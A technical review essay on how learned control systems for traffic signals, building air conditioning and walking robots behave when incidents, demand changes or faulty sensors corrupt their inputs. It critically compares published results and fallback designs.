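This index can rank policies in the wrong order. On a three-junction network from Cologne, the MPLight policy trained without incidents averaged 75 seconds in training and 218 seconds under incidents, for an index of 1.92. The policy trained with incidents averaged 244 seconds in training and 248 seconds in the test, for an index of 0.02. The incident-trained policy therefore appears almost perfectly robust, yet its trips under incidents took 30 seconds longer than the other policy's. Its index is low only because it was already slow in training. A blocked lane also delays traffic under any controller, so part of the 1.92 is not due to the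 policy.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the index is poorly suited to comparing training conditions. They also compare the policies with *max-pressure* control, a simple rule that gives green to the phase with the highest pressure. On the seven-junction Ingolstadt network, max-pressure averaged 137 seconds under incidents and beat all six trained policies.

The fairest way to judge incident training is to compare travel times under incidents directly. Policies trained without incidents had shorter travel times in eight of the 15 combinations of method and network. Nguyen and colleagues conclude from results like these that such policies generalise better, but the results support only the weaker claim that incident training doesn't reliably help. Travel times varied widely between test episodes. If the 100 episodes per test were independent, only eight of the 15 differences exceed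 two standard errors. Policies trained with incidents had shorter travel times in five of those eight cases, and four of those five used FMA2C.

But training on incidents sometimes made results much worse. On the 21-junction Ingolstadt network, IDQN averaged 453 seconds under incidents when it had trained on them and 285 seconds when it had not.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the policies adapted too closely to the particular incidents they trained on. The amount of training is consistent with this. IDQN and MPLight trained for 100 episodes, or 200 incidents. The 16-junction grid has 48 roads between junctions, and each can lose one, two or three lanes, which makes 144 combinations, so 200 incidents would cover each one once or twice at best. FMA2C trained for 1,400 episodes and benefited from incidents on four of the five networks, but it also differs from the other two methods in design.

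The way the researchers chose the final policies may also have contributed. They kept the policy with the lowest travel time over ten consecutive training episodes. When incidents are random, a run of mild ones also lowers travel time, so this method can select a lucky policy over a better one.

Continued learning after deployment did not reliably help either. When incidents began on the grid, IDQN's travel time rose from about 150 seconds to nearly 400, then fell gradually but remained volatile. MPLight and FMA2C got worse over time. By contrast, a controller at one junction in a 2019 study adapted to a surge within a couple of episodes. FMA2C did adapt on the 21-junction Ingolstadt network, where it settled at about 303 seconds, compared with 334 under a greedy rule.

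In a November 2026 follow-up, *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues trained five learning methods with and without incidents and tested both versions under new incidents. On the grid, four of the five methods did better when trained without incidents, whereas on the 21-junction Ingolstadt network, four did better when trained with them.

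The two studies share three methods and these two networks, and they agree on which kind of training is better in four of the six combinations. One disagreement is over IDQN in Ingolstadt, which did far better without incident training in the 2025 study but better with it in the 2026 study. The simulation settings differ slightly, and each study trained only one policy per version, so luck in training could account for much of the pattern. Only repeated training runs could show whether it does.

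The follow-up also shows that an average can hide large differences between scenarios. On the grid, the better version of IDQN, trained without incidents, averaged about 150 seconds in three of the five test scenarios. In the most severe scenario, one road closed completely and another lost two of its three lanes, both until the end of the simulated hour. IDQN's average rose to 573 seconds, compared with 349 for fixed timing.

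### One demand pattern or three

Kwesiga and colleagues studied a single junction to find out whether it helps to train on several patterns of demand instead of one. Each pattern is a table of how many cars an hour travel from each road to each other road. Model I trained only on pattern A, and Model II trained on patterns A, B and C in parallel. Patterns D, E and F were reserved for testing. The study compared both models with optimised actuated control.

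Training on varied traffic barely reduced performance on familiar traffic. On pattern A, both models cut average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the direction of travel. Model II did slightly worse than Model I on two left turns and about as well elsewhere. However, Model II took about 1,250 simulated hours of learning to settle, compared with fewer than 500 for Model I.

The models differed most on pattern D. Model I caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound traffic going straight or turning left. Model II beat actuated control on most movements, including the busiest, but was slightly worse for two left turns with only 60 cars an hour. Its reward adds up delay over all cars, so a movement with few cars has little influence on the score. A city might object to longer delays on those turns even when the average delay falls.

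Kwesiga and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a pattern is by subtracting an image-processing similarity score from 1, so 0 means identical patterns. They describe D as highly dissimilar, and its distance from A is the largest in their table.

| Test pattern | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | 0.491 |
| E | 0.216 | 0.394 | 0.205 |
| F | 0.455 | 0.347 | 0.347 |

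But 0.603 is the distance between D and the pattern Model I trained on. Model II had also trained on B, which is only 0.349 from D, and every test pattern was within that distance of one of its training patterns. Model II's success on D could mean that variety taught it a more general way of controlling traffic, or that one of its three training patterns was closer to D. Training a third model only on B would help separate these explanations. If it did as well on D as Model II, closeness would be enough to explain Model II's success.

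The study provides little evidence about surges. Kwesiga and colleagues deliberately kept demand between 50 and 105 per cent of the junction's capacity, the range where the choice of controller matters most. Each test also used one traffic pattern throughout, so the models never had to handle a queue left over from a different pattern.

### Does wider variety help?

If three demand patterns are better than one, a much wider mix of conditions might be better still. *Domain randomisation* applies this idea by drawing new simulator conditions at random for each training episode, in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation.

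In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested it directly on ten networks of 1 to 16 junctions. They trained controllers in one traffic simulator and used a second, with deliberate changes, as a stand-in for the real world. For the sensor tests, the changes were random noise, detectors that read zero for the whole hour, and detectors that covered only a short stretch of road. Domain randomisation drew a new mixture of all three for each training episode.

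The next table shows selected average travel times, in seconds, for one type of controller. The symbol σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

| Network and sensor problem | No extra training | Domain randomisation | Fixed timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City, 1 junction, detectors cover 100 m | 2,333 | 139 | 183 |
| Tempe, 1 junction, detectors cover 10 m | 900 | 160 | 198 |
| Bullhead City, 1 junction, noise σ = 10 | 1,448 | 135 | 183 |
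| Ingolstadt, 1 junction, noise σ = 3 | 40 | 108 | 54 |
| Hangzhou, 16 junctions, noise σ = 3 | 479 | 775 | 559 |

In the first three rows, the controller did far worse than fixed timing when trained without domain randomisation, and better than fixed timing when trained with it. In the last two rows, the controller beat fixed timing only when trained without domain randomisation.

With noise at σ = 3 and σ = 5, domain randomisation made travel times worse on six of the ten networks, but it did so on two at σ = 10 and one at σ = 20. Training noise only went up to σ = 5, so the method helped most often at noise levels above those used in training. This may be because the resulting policy relies less on its readings, so it performs somewhat worse when they are nearly right but avoids very poor results when they are badly wrong.

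Failed detectors did the least damage of the three sensor problems, but the remedies worked worst on them. With this controller, even the best of the six methods tested, which included domain randomisation, tended to leave traffic slower than no remedy. The apparent conflict with the 2019 study, in which controllers did worse if they had not trained on sensor failures, may come from a difference in training. The 2019 controllers trained on exactly the fault they later faced, while Al Rafi and colleagues mixed failures with noise and short detection zones. The benchmark is therefore evidence against broad randomisation as a remedy for failed detectors, and weaker evidence against training on one known fault. Its results also rest on a single training run for each combination of method, network and problem.

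In the benchmark, 5 to 70 per cent of lane detectors failed. The upper end is a stress test, but the lower rates are realistic. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors in which a quarter reported no data.

### Recognising the disruption

The amount and variety of training can't explain everything. It may also matter whether a controller's inputs reveal which condition it is in. A change in demand pattern appears directly in the vehicle counts, so one policy can learn different responses to different patterns. But a blocked lane looks much like an ordinary long queue in the inputs, and a dead detector looks much like an empty road. A policy trained on conditions it can't tell apart can only learn a compromise between the responses they require.

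This would explain why variety helped more in Kwesiga and colleagues' study than in the 2025 incident study. Nguyen and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that exposure to incidents does not help without explicit awareness of them.

Their 2026 experiments partly test this idea, and the result supports it less than one might expect. Every ten seconds, the main controller, GNN-MPC, uses a neural network to predict how queues will respond to possible signal plans and picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, rather than following a fixed policy. It also receives immediate notice of where an incident is and how many lanes it blocks. When Nguyen and colleagues withheld this notice, average travel time rose by only 2.1 seconds on the grid and showed no clear change in Ingolstadt.

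One possible reason is that GNN-MPC uses a short history of measurements, which can show that a queue isn't moving. The five learning methods in that study also received no notice of incidents, and giving them notice would be a more direct test. If they then benefited from incident training on both networks, the lack of notice would explain why they hadn't before.

Detecting more of the queue made a much larger difference. In Ingolstadt, most lanes at the stop line are short (median 24 metres), so detectors that cover only these lanes miss every car waiting further back. Adding a count of those cars, and retraining GNN-MPC to use it, cut average travel time from 306 to 233 seconds. Without the count, about 174 of the 4,240 scheduled cars never entered the simulated network, compared with 12 with it. Nguyen and colleagues included the waiting time of these cars in their averages, and a test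 that counted only cars already on the network would have missed much of the benefit.

The clearest evidence that it helps to estimate what has changed comes from a different kind of disruption, delayed signals. Al Rafi and colleagues made requested phases start 20 to 60 seconds late. One method trained under a 20-second delay but still chose its actions from the current readings, and it recovered little of the lost performance. Another predicted the traffic at the time the new phase would begin and recovered most of it. Training with the delay was not enough without an estimate of the state in which the controller's action would take effect.

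For sensor problems, too, the method with the best median result estimated what the corrupted readings should have been. *MDRC* takes the same approach, with more realistic tests. Its developers disabled half the detector channels in an hour of real roadside measurements to test whether the software could recover the missing information. They also connected it to physical sensors and a commercial signal controller. Alternatively, a system that detects a fault could switch to a simpler controller until the readings return.

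### Does network size matter?

In a preliminary experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a controller similar to the 2019 one on three junctions, then tested it on the same three and on a network of 30. They adjusted demand so that queues on the two networks were about equally long before any disruption. Missing readings and doubled demand both harmed performance more on the larger network. But the controller hadn't been trained on that network, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of unfamiliarity. Training another controller on the 30 junctions and testing both controllers on both networks would separate the two effects.

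Other results suggest that size is not the main factor. The grid and the Ingolstadt network in the 2026 incident study are similar in size, with 16 and 21 junctions, yet incident training tended to hurt on one and help on the other. They differ more in layout, since the grid is uniform while Ingolstadt has irregular junctions and many short lanes. In Sim2Signal, the largest losses tended to occur where traffic was already congested. With noise at σ = 10, the controller without extra training lost 1,331 seconds per trip at a single junction in Bullhead City, but only 246 on the 16-junction network in Hangzhou.

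## Building temperature control: replacing a faulty reading

Engineers can repair bad readings and leave the policy as it is, instead of training it to cope with them. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2021) presents an early system of this kind for air conditioning. The system kept simulated rooms comfortable even when most thermometer readings were random numbers, but it did less well when false readings came in runs of a few minutes. The paper doesn't test a more ordinary fault, a thermometer that always reads a few degrees low, and the system's design seems to offer little protection against it.

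### Estimating, selecting and acting

Xu and colleagues modeled two buildings in EnergyPlus, a detailed building simulator, with August weather from Riverside, California. One building had a single room and the other had four. Fans blew air at 10 °C into each room, and every 15 minutes the controller set each room's airflow to one of two levels. The controller's goal was to keep every room between 19 and 24 °C at the lowest energy cost. The thermometers reported once a minute.

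A neural network called the predictor estimates the present room temperatures from the previous 20 minutes of indoor temperatures, outdoor temperatures and airflow settings. It doesn't use the present reading. A second network, the selector, receives the same history and two candidates, the thermometer's reading and the predictor's estimate. It picks the one it rates as more accurate. The controller, a Q-learning policy like the one at the 2019 junction, treats the chosen value as an ordinary reading. In symbols:

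x̂(t) = f(h(t)),  z(t) = o(t) or x̂(t),  a(t) = π(z(t), w(t))

Here h is the history, x̂ the estimate, o the raw reading, z the selector's choice, and w the time and weather. Unlike the policies of some walking robots, π needs no memory of its own, because the predictor and the selector supply it.

### How the parts learn

Xu and colleagues trained the three networks separately and then joined them. To train the predictor, they recorded eight days of data while a simple on-off controller ran. They assumed the thermometers in a new building are correct during those first days, so if one had a calibration error from the factory, the predictor would be trained on its wrong readings as if they were correct. They then replaced a tenth of the readings in the predictor's inputs with random values. In preliminary experiments, this gave better predictions than training on clean inputs or on inputs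 with frequent faults.

The researchers trained the selector network on examples with known answers, taken from the same records. In some examples, they paired a correct temperature with a false one, in either order, and trained the network to pick the correct one. In others, they paired two false temperatures and trained it to pick the one closer to the correct value, because both candidates may be wrong in use.

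Eight days is a long time to wait for a working predictor, so Xu and colleagues added a rough physical model of a room:

T(t+1) = α T(t) + β m(t+1) + κ T_out(t+1) + e(t+1)

T is the room temperature, m the flow of cooled air, T_out the outdoor temperature, and e a correction based on recent errors. The coefficients α, β and κ come from a short stretch of records. The model's typical error is 0.83 degrees, which is large because the room's temperature changes by at most about 0.25 degrees between steps.

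The researchers can still use the model to train the predictor. In the first stage, they start the model from a random plausible state, run it forward for 20 steps, hide one temperature and train the predictor to fill it in. In the second stage, they train the predictor briefly on the model and then on real records, and move its original weights a small way towards the weights this produces. (The printed formula has a minus sign that would move them away, presumably a misprint.) They then finish training on the real records.

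To measure what each stage contributes, they left one or both out. The table shows the predictor's typical error in degrees (root mean square).

| Training | 12 hours of records | 2 days | 8 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records only | 0.650 | 0.265 | 0.137 |
| Copying the physical model, then real records | 0.649 | 0.258 | 0.149 |
| First stage, then real records | 0.354 | 0.178 | 0.094 |
| Second stage, then real records | 0.351 | 0.200 | 0.081 |
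| Both stages, then real records | 0.261 | 0.130 | 0.045 |

With both stages, two days of records gave slightly better predictions than eight days without the stages. Simply copying the model first hardly helped, and with eight days of records it made the predictor slightly worse.

These tests used fault-free data and removed only parts of the predictor's training. Xu and colleagues never removed the selector or replaced it with a simple rule, so the experiments can't show how much of the benefit requires neural networks. A simple rule might have done well, because the false readings are random values between 10 and 40 °C. If a room is at 22 °C, such a value falls within one degree of the true temperature only one time in 15. A rule that ignored any sudden jump of more than a degree and kept the last accepted reading would catch the other 14.

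### Comfort and cost under injected faults

Xu and colleagues injected two patterns of faults. In the first, each reading had a fixed probability of being false, independent of the previous reading. In the second, a fault began with probability 0.1 at each one-minute step and lasted up to five minutes. For the four-room building, the next table gives the average share of time a room spent outside the comfort range and the energy cost in the study's own units.

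| Faults | Outside range, no repair | Cost, no repair | Outside range, repair | Cost, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 258 | 0.8% | 259 |
| 10% of readings | 5.1% | 246 | 0.6% | 259 |
| 40% of readings | 22.2% | 221 | 0.8% | 302 |
| 80% of readings | 48.1% | 188 | 1.2% | 321 |
| Runs of 3 minutes | 20.3% | 219 | 3.8% | 269 |
| Runs of 5 minutes | 29.3% | 211 | 8.8% | 261 |

The repair has almost no downside when the thermometers work, and its result with 80 per cent false readings is impressive. Without the repair, the controller often failed to cool rooms that needed it at that fault level. This cut the energy cost by 27 per cent, so a building manager who checked only the bills would have seen a saving.

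With the repair, the cost rose by 24 per cent. Xu and colleagues describe the extra cost as small, which better fits the single room, where the increase was about 8 per cent. The cost probably rose because the estimates were too warm, so the controller cooled the rooms more than necessary while keeping them within the comfort range. This kind of error doesn't show up in the share of time outside the range.

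Runs of false readings were harder to repair than independent faults. With five-minute runs, between 36 and 41 per cent of readings are false, depending on whether a new fault can begin during an old one, which is close to the 40 per cent of independent faults in the third row. The unrepaired controller did somewhat worse under the runs, but the repaired one did more than ten times worse, and its worst room was outside the range 18 per cent of the time. The predictor can apparently pick out a few correct readings scattered among many false ones, but it does poorly when all the most recent readings are false.

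Xu and colleagues report that the repair cut time outside the comfort range by 55 to 86 per cent, but their own figures for two-minute runs in the single room give a reduction of only 39 per cent, from 2.35 per cent without the repair to 1.43 per cent with it. They give no spread over repeated runs, so small differences between rows may be chance.

### A thermometer that reads three degrees low

Five minutes is short for a sensor fault. Suppose instead that a thermometer starts reading three degrees too low at ten o'clock and stays that way. Xu and colleagues tested only cooling, so this example hypothetically applies their design to a heated room. Every 15 minutes, the policy turns the heating on if the temperature it receives is below 21 °C, and off otherwise. The room warms by one degree in 15 minutes with the heating on and cools by half a degree with it off.

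| Time | True temperature, no selector | Policy receives | Heating | True temperature, selector | Policy receives | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 21.5 | 18.5 | on | 21.5 | 21.5 | off |
| 10:15 | 22.5 | 19.5 | on | 21.0 | 21.0 | off |
| 10:30 | 23.5 | 20.5 | on | 20.5 | 17.5 | on |
| 10:45 | 24.5 | 21.5 | off | 21.5 | 18.5 | on |
| 11:00 | 24.0 | 21.0 | off | 22.5 | 19.5 | on |
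| 11:15 | 23.5 | 20.5 | on | 23.5 | 20.5 | on |
| 11:30 | 24.5 | 21.5 | off | 24.5 | 21.5 | off |

Without the selector, the heating comes on immediately and the room passes 24 degrees by 10:45. The selector keeps the heating off by picking the estimate, because the first false reading implies a drop of three degrees in a minute, which is faster than any room cools. The example assumes that the selector still works at 10:15, when only five of the 20 readings in the history are correct.

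By 10:30 all 20 readings are three degrees too low. The predictor continues the series it receives, so its estimate is also about three degrees too low. The selector's two candidates now agree, but both are wrong. The room overheats just as it did without the repair, but 45 minutes later than it did then.

The physical model gives only weak evidence of the fault. Suppose the thermometer reads T + b and the model is exact without its correction term. The model starts from the false reading and predicts T(t+1) + αb for the next minute, while the thermometer reads T(t+1) + b. The difference is (1 − α)b. If α is 0.995 and b is −3, the difference is 0.015 degrees in size, a third of the typical error of the best predictor.

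Storing the selected temperatures in the history instead of the raw readings would keep the false values out, but the predictor would then predict from its own earlier estimates for as long as the fault lasted. An error of 0.05 degrees a minute, always in the same direction, adds up to three degrees in an hour.

Drift is even harder to catch because the reading never jumps. A thermometer that drifts by a tenth of a degree a day changes by about a thousandth of a degree in 20 minutes. Xu and colleagues cite a finding that bias and drift account for more than a quarter of faults in one common type of air-conditioning unit. They chose short, severe faults because earlier work had concentrated on fixed bias and they also wanted to cover attacks by hackers.

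A longer memory delays the problem without removing it. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling system that fills a missing reading with the usual value for that unit at that time of day. Each day, the system updates the usual value to the average of its previous value and the new reading. It leaves filled-in values out of this average, but it can't detect a false reading that looks plausible. If a thermometer reads three degrees too low for three days and then stops working, the system fills the gap with a value that is 2.6 degrees too low.

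Other sensors provide better evidence. In *A Distributed Virtual Sensor Scheme for Smart Buildings based on Adaptive Approximation*, Reppa, Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed software that treats a building as a set of connected zones, locates the faulty sensor and estimates the size of its error. Subtracting that estimate can correct a constant bias, whereas choosing between two candidate values doesn't help if both have the same bias. For example, when a heated room is held at a false 21 degrees, the thermometer reading looks normal, but the air leaving the room is too warm.

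Working sensors can also disagree. In a home described in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), the learned controller used the temperature of the air returning to the heating and cooling unit, while the thermostat that carried out its commands used its own, coarser sensor. The thermostat often stopped the system early, so the system used less energy than the policy predicted, and the controller, which was still learning, received biased data. Neither sensor was broken, so a repair system that treated every disagreement as a fault would have corrected a valid reading.

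### Unusual heat and false alarms

The predictor's inputs include neither sunshine nor the number of people in a room. Suppose a crowd warms a room by 0.1 degrees a minute more than the predictor expects. While the thermometer works, the history is correct up to the previous minute, so the estimate is only about 0.1 degrees off, and rejecting a correct reading would do little harm. But if the thermometer fails for 15 minutes while the crowd is there, the estimate may miss 1.5 degrees of warming. Xu and colleagues didn't test the repair when a fault and a surge in heat coincide, which is when it is weakest.

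This assumes that the predictor's error grows gradually. A neural network can also fail outright in conditions outside its training data. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with a learned controller trained on about a month of data from January and February. On a much hotter day in March, it shut off the cooling in the afternoon although the room was already too warm. That network was a controller, but a predictor trained on eight days in August is based on even less data.

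False alarms can easily outnumber real ones because thermometers are usually right. Suppose 0.1 per cent of readings are false, and a selector rejects 95 per cent of them but also 1 per cent of correct readings. About 91 per cent of its rejections are then mistakes. Xu and colleagues don't report these error rates, but their fault-free results suggest that such mistakes do little harm on ordinary days.

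*Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (Saad Saoud, 2026) found that cleaning a signal can make decisions worse, using a simulation of four buildings with five zones each. The controller follows a simple rule rather than a learned policy, increasing ventilation when carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million. With ordinary noise and drift, it made a different decision from a controller with perfect information 2.6 per cent of the time. Replacing each reading with the median of the last three raised this to 6.3 per cent, because the median lags behind the true value by up to half an hour.

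Few of the wrong decisions mattered. With eight times the normal drift and no smoothing, 7 per cent of decisions differed, yet comfort fell by less than 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 11 points when there was no control at all. The carbon dioxide results are less informative because sensor errors had little room to make things worse. Levels were above 1,000 parts per million 41 per cent of the time even with perfect information, and 48 per cent of the time without control. The simulated drift moved up and down at random. Saad Saoud names a constant bias as an important next test because it pushes every decision near the threshold in the same direction.

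### Bad readings in a working hotel

The hotel system's temperature forecaster learns from every new reading, so a false reading also becomes a training example, a risk that a frozen policy doesn't have. Ali and colleagues therefore put five checks between a reading and the forecaster's weights. These include filling in missing values, forcing temperatures into a plausible range, and limiting how far one update can move the weights. The researchers replayed eighteen months of hotel data through the forecaster. The data included three spikes of 3.3 to 5.1 degrees, and the forecasts settled again within one to nine five-minute cycles. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that a false reading inside the plausible range still affects the forecast.

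The learned controller for the cooling valves is a separate program. Since September 2026 it has run on 104 units in *shadow mode*, where it calculates commands that are not carried out. Shadow mode can reveal strange commands but not how errors build up in a feedback loop, because the commands never change a room's temperature.

One of the controller's safeguards limits valve movement to ten percentage points per five-minute cycle, whatever the policy requests. A single false reading therefore has little effect, but a lasting sensor bias can still move a valve from closed to fully open in 50 minutes. An energy meter at the hotel also needs repair, so the researchers can't yet calculate the controller's effect on energy use.

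### Handing over to a simpler controller

If the readings are too poor to repair, the system can stop using the learned policy. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues (2024) did this for traffic signals, with a system that switches from a learned policy to a cyclic one depending on the quality of the observations. A controller that gives each phase green in turn can't deny a road green because a sensor falsely reads zero. *RobustLight* instead restores noisy or missing traffic data with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise, and leaves the existing signal controller in place.

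The 2019 junction gives a rough idea of what switching could achieve. With long outages of whole phases, all four queue inputs were correct 48 per cent of the time. If the junction used the learned policy during those periods and the fixed timetable otherwise, the weighted average of their travel times (202 and 341 seconds) would be about 274 seconds. Under the same faults, the learned controller alone took 281 seconds when trained with dropout and 437 without. Switching might therefore have cut travel time substantially for the controller trained without dropout, but only slightly for the one trained with it. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the system recognises every fault immediately and that no queues carry over from one controller to the other.

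Replacing a faulty reading with an estimate suits short faults, because the estimate uses whatever correct information remains but gets worse as the fault continues. Switching to a timetable is better for longer faults, since its performance is mediocre from the start but doesn't decline while the sensor stays broken. A system could use the estimate for the first 15 minutes and then switch to the timetable, provided it can still tell that the sensor is faulty.

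The fallback also has to suit the demand at the time. Sazanov, Shkodyrev and Ustinov generate backup traffic-signal plans for each hour from statistics of the learned controller's behaviour. These plans can reflect the usual rush hour, but probably not an unexpected surge. If the fallback is a human operator, many simultaneous requests can overload the operator, as happened with robotaxis in San Francisco.

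Buildings have no close equivalent of the cyclic signal. An ordinary thermostat could be the fallback, but it makes the same mistake if it reads the same faulty thermometer. A schedule based on the hour and the outdoor temperature avoids this, but it can't respond to a crowded room. The decision to switch can also depend on the faulty sensor. The hotel system is designed to return its learned controller to shadow mode when the measured rate of comfort violations reaches 60 per cent. A thermometer that reads three degrees low would probably not trigger this, because the controller would keep the false reading on target.

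## Walking robots whose terrain sensors fail

In the air-conditioning system, the estimate that replaced a bad temperature reading came from the same thermometer's earlier readings, so a lasting bias affected both. A walking robot has a better check, because its camera measures the height of the ground ahead and its foot lands there a moment later. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained a policy in simulation to use this check. The policy then kept a four-legged robot called ANYmal walking outdoors when snow and vegetation spoiled its terrain readings. Later teams have covered or blinded the camera on purpose, and their results suggest that a robot can climb stairs by feel but can't cross a gap.

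### Seeing the ground and feeling it

Roboticists distinguish *exteroception*, the sensing of the surroundings, from *proprioception*, the sensing of the robot's own body. ANYmal senses terrain with depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in the image, or with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Software combines these measurements into a map of ground heights around the robot. The robot senses its own body with encoders, which measure the angle and speed of each joint, and an inertial sensor, which measures how the body tilts and turns.

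Terrain sensors go wrong in ordinary conditions, even when no hardware is broken. Tall grass and snow look like solid obstacles, and the error can last as long as the robot stays in them. Reflective surfaces such as water can be missing from the map. If the robot's estimate of its position drifts, the whole map shifts relative to the ground.

Because of such errors, the most robust walking robots before 2022 used no terrain sensors. This made them slower, because they could detect a step only when they hit it.

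### A teacher with a perfect map

Miki and colleagues trained a *teacher* policy and then a *student* policy. The teacher learned by trial and error in a simulator that gave it the exact ground heights around each foot, along with facts that a real robot can't measure directly, such as the friction under its feet. The student received only joint and inertial readings and a corrupted version of the heights. It learned by copying the teacher's actions in the same situations. It also had to reconstruct the true heights from its own inputs, which encouraged it to retain information that helped correct the corrupted ones.

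At the start of each training episode, the simulator picked one of three levels of map quality:

| Share of episodes | Error in the map | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Small random errors | Normal operation |
| 30% | Large offsets that differ between feet | Position drift or soft ground |
| 10% | Very large noise at every point | Covered sensors or failed mapping |

The errors moved points sideways as well as up and down. Some changed at every step, while others stayed constant for the whole episode. The simulator also divided the ground into patches and gave each patch its own height error, to imitate a robot walking off a path into deep snow. The errors grew larger as training progressed.

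The student is a recurrent network, which means that it carries a memory h from one step to the next. It combines its inputs as follows:

(b′(t), h(t+1)) = RNN(p(t), m(t), h(t))

α(t) = σ(g_a(b′(t)))

b(t) = g_b(b′(t)) + α(t) ⊙ m(t)

Here p stands for the body readings and m for the features that the network extracts from the map. g_a and g_b are small networks, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers element by element. The student bases its action on b, its estimate of its situation. The *gate* α controls how much of the map enters that estimate directly.

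Suppose one feature in m represented a 20 cm step just ahead, although real features rarely have such a clear meaning. With α at 0.9, the map would add 18 cm to the estimate. With α at 0.1, it would add only 2 cm, and the estimate would depend mainly on g_b, which draws on the legs and the memory. The student learned when to close the gate during training, because relying on a bad map made its actions differ from the teacher's. Even when α is zero, m can still influence b through the recurrent network.

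### Foam, a transparent block and a mountain

In the laboratory, Miki and colleagues tested the robot on misleading terrain. A foam block looked solid but gave way under the foot, and a transparent block was invisible to the cameras. The researchers also read out the student's internal estimate of the ground. With the foam, the estimate matched the map until a foot sank in, then dropped. With the transparent block, it stayed flat until the legs struck the block, then rose. The robot still went up and down steps with its terrain sensors completely covered. The paper does not report the number of attempts, so these tests show that the correction can work but not how often it does.

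The robot completed a 2.2 km hike on Mount Etzel, near Zurich, with 120 metres of climbing, and did not fall. The hike took 78 minutes, close to the 76 that a hiking planner recommends for people. In the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a 2021 competition for robots that explore tunnels and caves, robots running this controller covered more than 1,700 metres without a fall.

That is a strong result for a policy trained in a simulator, but it only weakly bounds the risk of falling. If falls happen at random at a constant rate, 3.9 km without one rules out only rates above about one fall per 1.3 km, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The map was also good for part of that distance, so there is even less evidence about walking with a bad map.

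Miki and colleagues compared their new controller with their laboratory's 2020 controller, which had no terrain sensors. On flat ground the older controller reached 0.6 metres a second, half the new one's speed of 1.2. The new controller also climbed steps of about 30 cm, well above the older one's limit. Some of this lead may come from other changes in training between 2020 and 2022. Still, the comparison suggests that a robot loses roughly half its speed when its terrain sensors fail, as long as it can cross the ground by feel.

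### Why the robot could recover

The legs provide independent evidence at every step about the quantity that the map reports, because a covered lens doesn't affect the joint encoders. The controllers at the 2019 junction had no such evidence because no other instrument counted the cars when a detector failed. With the evidence from its legs, the student could usually work out which kind of map it had, which may also explain why training on corrupted inputs worked here when broad randomisation often made traffic controllers worse.

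A robot's foot measures the ground at only one point, and only after landing. Memory makes that measurement useful for the next step, because after two stairs of equal height, a third is likely. But memory can also mislead a robot with a covered camera, which might expect another stair at the top of a staircase and take one unnecessarily high step.

Such a mistake need not cause a fall, because the robot can walk carefully by feel. The policy has already learned this slower gait, so no outside controller needs to take over. Some later studies train the gait deliberately.

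### Blinding the camera on purpose

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, also used a teacher and a student, but they randomly hid the map from the teacher during training, so it learned to walk with and without one. When the simulator corrupted the student's depth images, the student copied what the teacher did without a map. A second network learned to recognise corrupted images and, unlike the gate on ANYmal, blocked them completely. It blocked images when its score fell below 0.5 and let them through again only when the score reached 0.8, which kept it from switching rapidly back and forth.

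The next table shows how often simulated robots crossed each terrain under severe image corruption, as a percentage of 100 attempts.

| Terrain | Teacher always had the map | Teacher trained without it, no gate | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough flat ground | 0 | 96 | 100 |
| Uphill | 0 | 79 | 99 |
| Downhill | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| Stairs up | 0 | 73 | 95 |
| Stairs down | 0 | 91 | 100 |

Most of the benefit came from teaching the robot how to walk without vision. Wang and colleagues describe the version without a gate as close to the full system, but it failed 15 per cent of the time on average, compared with 1 per cent for the full system. That version also lacked the network's estimate of its own uncertainty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

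The zeros don't show that every teacher needs this training, because ANYmal's teacher always had a perfect map and its student still coped with covered sensors. But in PROOF, the student copies how the teacher behaves without the map, so a teacher that never practised that way probably gives the student nothing useful to copy.

Wang and colleagues then tested a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. They covered its camera, dazzled it with a flashlight, waved a mirror in front of it, and blurred or deleted its images in software. The robot walked on flat ground and on stairs at up to one metre a second, with five trials per combination. It failed only on stairs with strong motion blur, where it succeeded three times out of five at half a metre a second and twice out of five at one metre a second. A likely reason is that a blurred image still resembles terrain, whereas a covered lens is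 easy to recognise. With so few trials, even five successes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45 per cent.

In *RENet*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave a smaller robot, the Unitree Go1, two complete estimators, one using vision and body readings and the other using body readings alone. A third network learned to compress and rebuild the depth images from training. It rebuilt unfamiliar images badly, so a large error suggested that the camera was unreliable. When the researchers covered the camera during a run, the robot switched estimators and kept walking. It also completed a one-kilometre outdoor course through dense grass and over stairs. In simulation, robots with only the vision-based estimator wobbled under moderate image noise and fell under heavy noise.

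To avoid constant switching, the software smooths its trust P in the camera:

P(t) = 0.9 P(t−1) + 0.1 v(t),

where v is 1 for a familiar image and 0 otherwise. The robot uses vision while P is above 0.5. Starting from full trust, P needs seven unfamiliar images to fall below that level. The network checks ten images a second, so the switch should take about 0.7 seconds, during which a robot walking at 0.6 metres a second covers 42 cm. Zhang and colleagues report a delay below 0.04 seconds, which the published formula doesn't explain.

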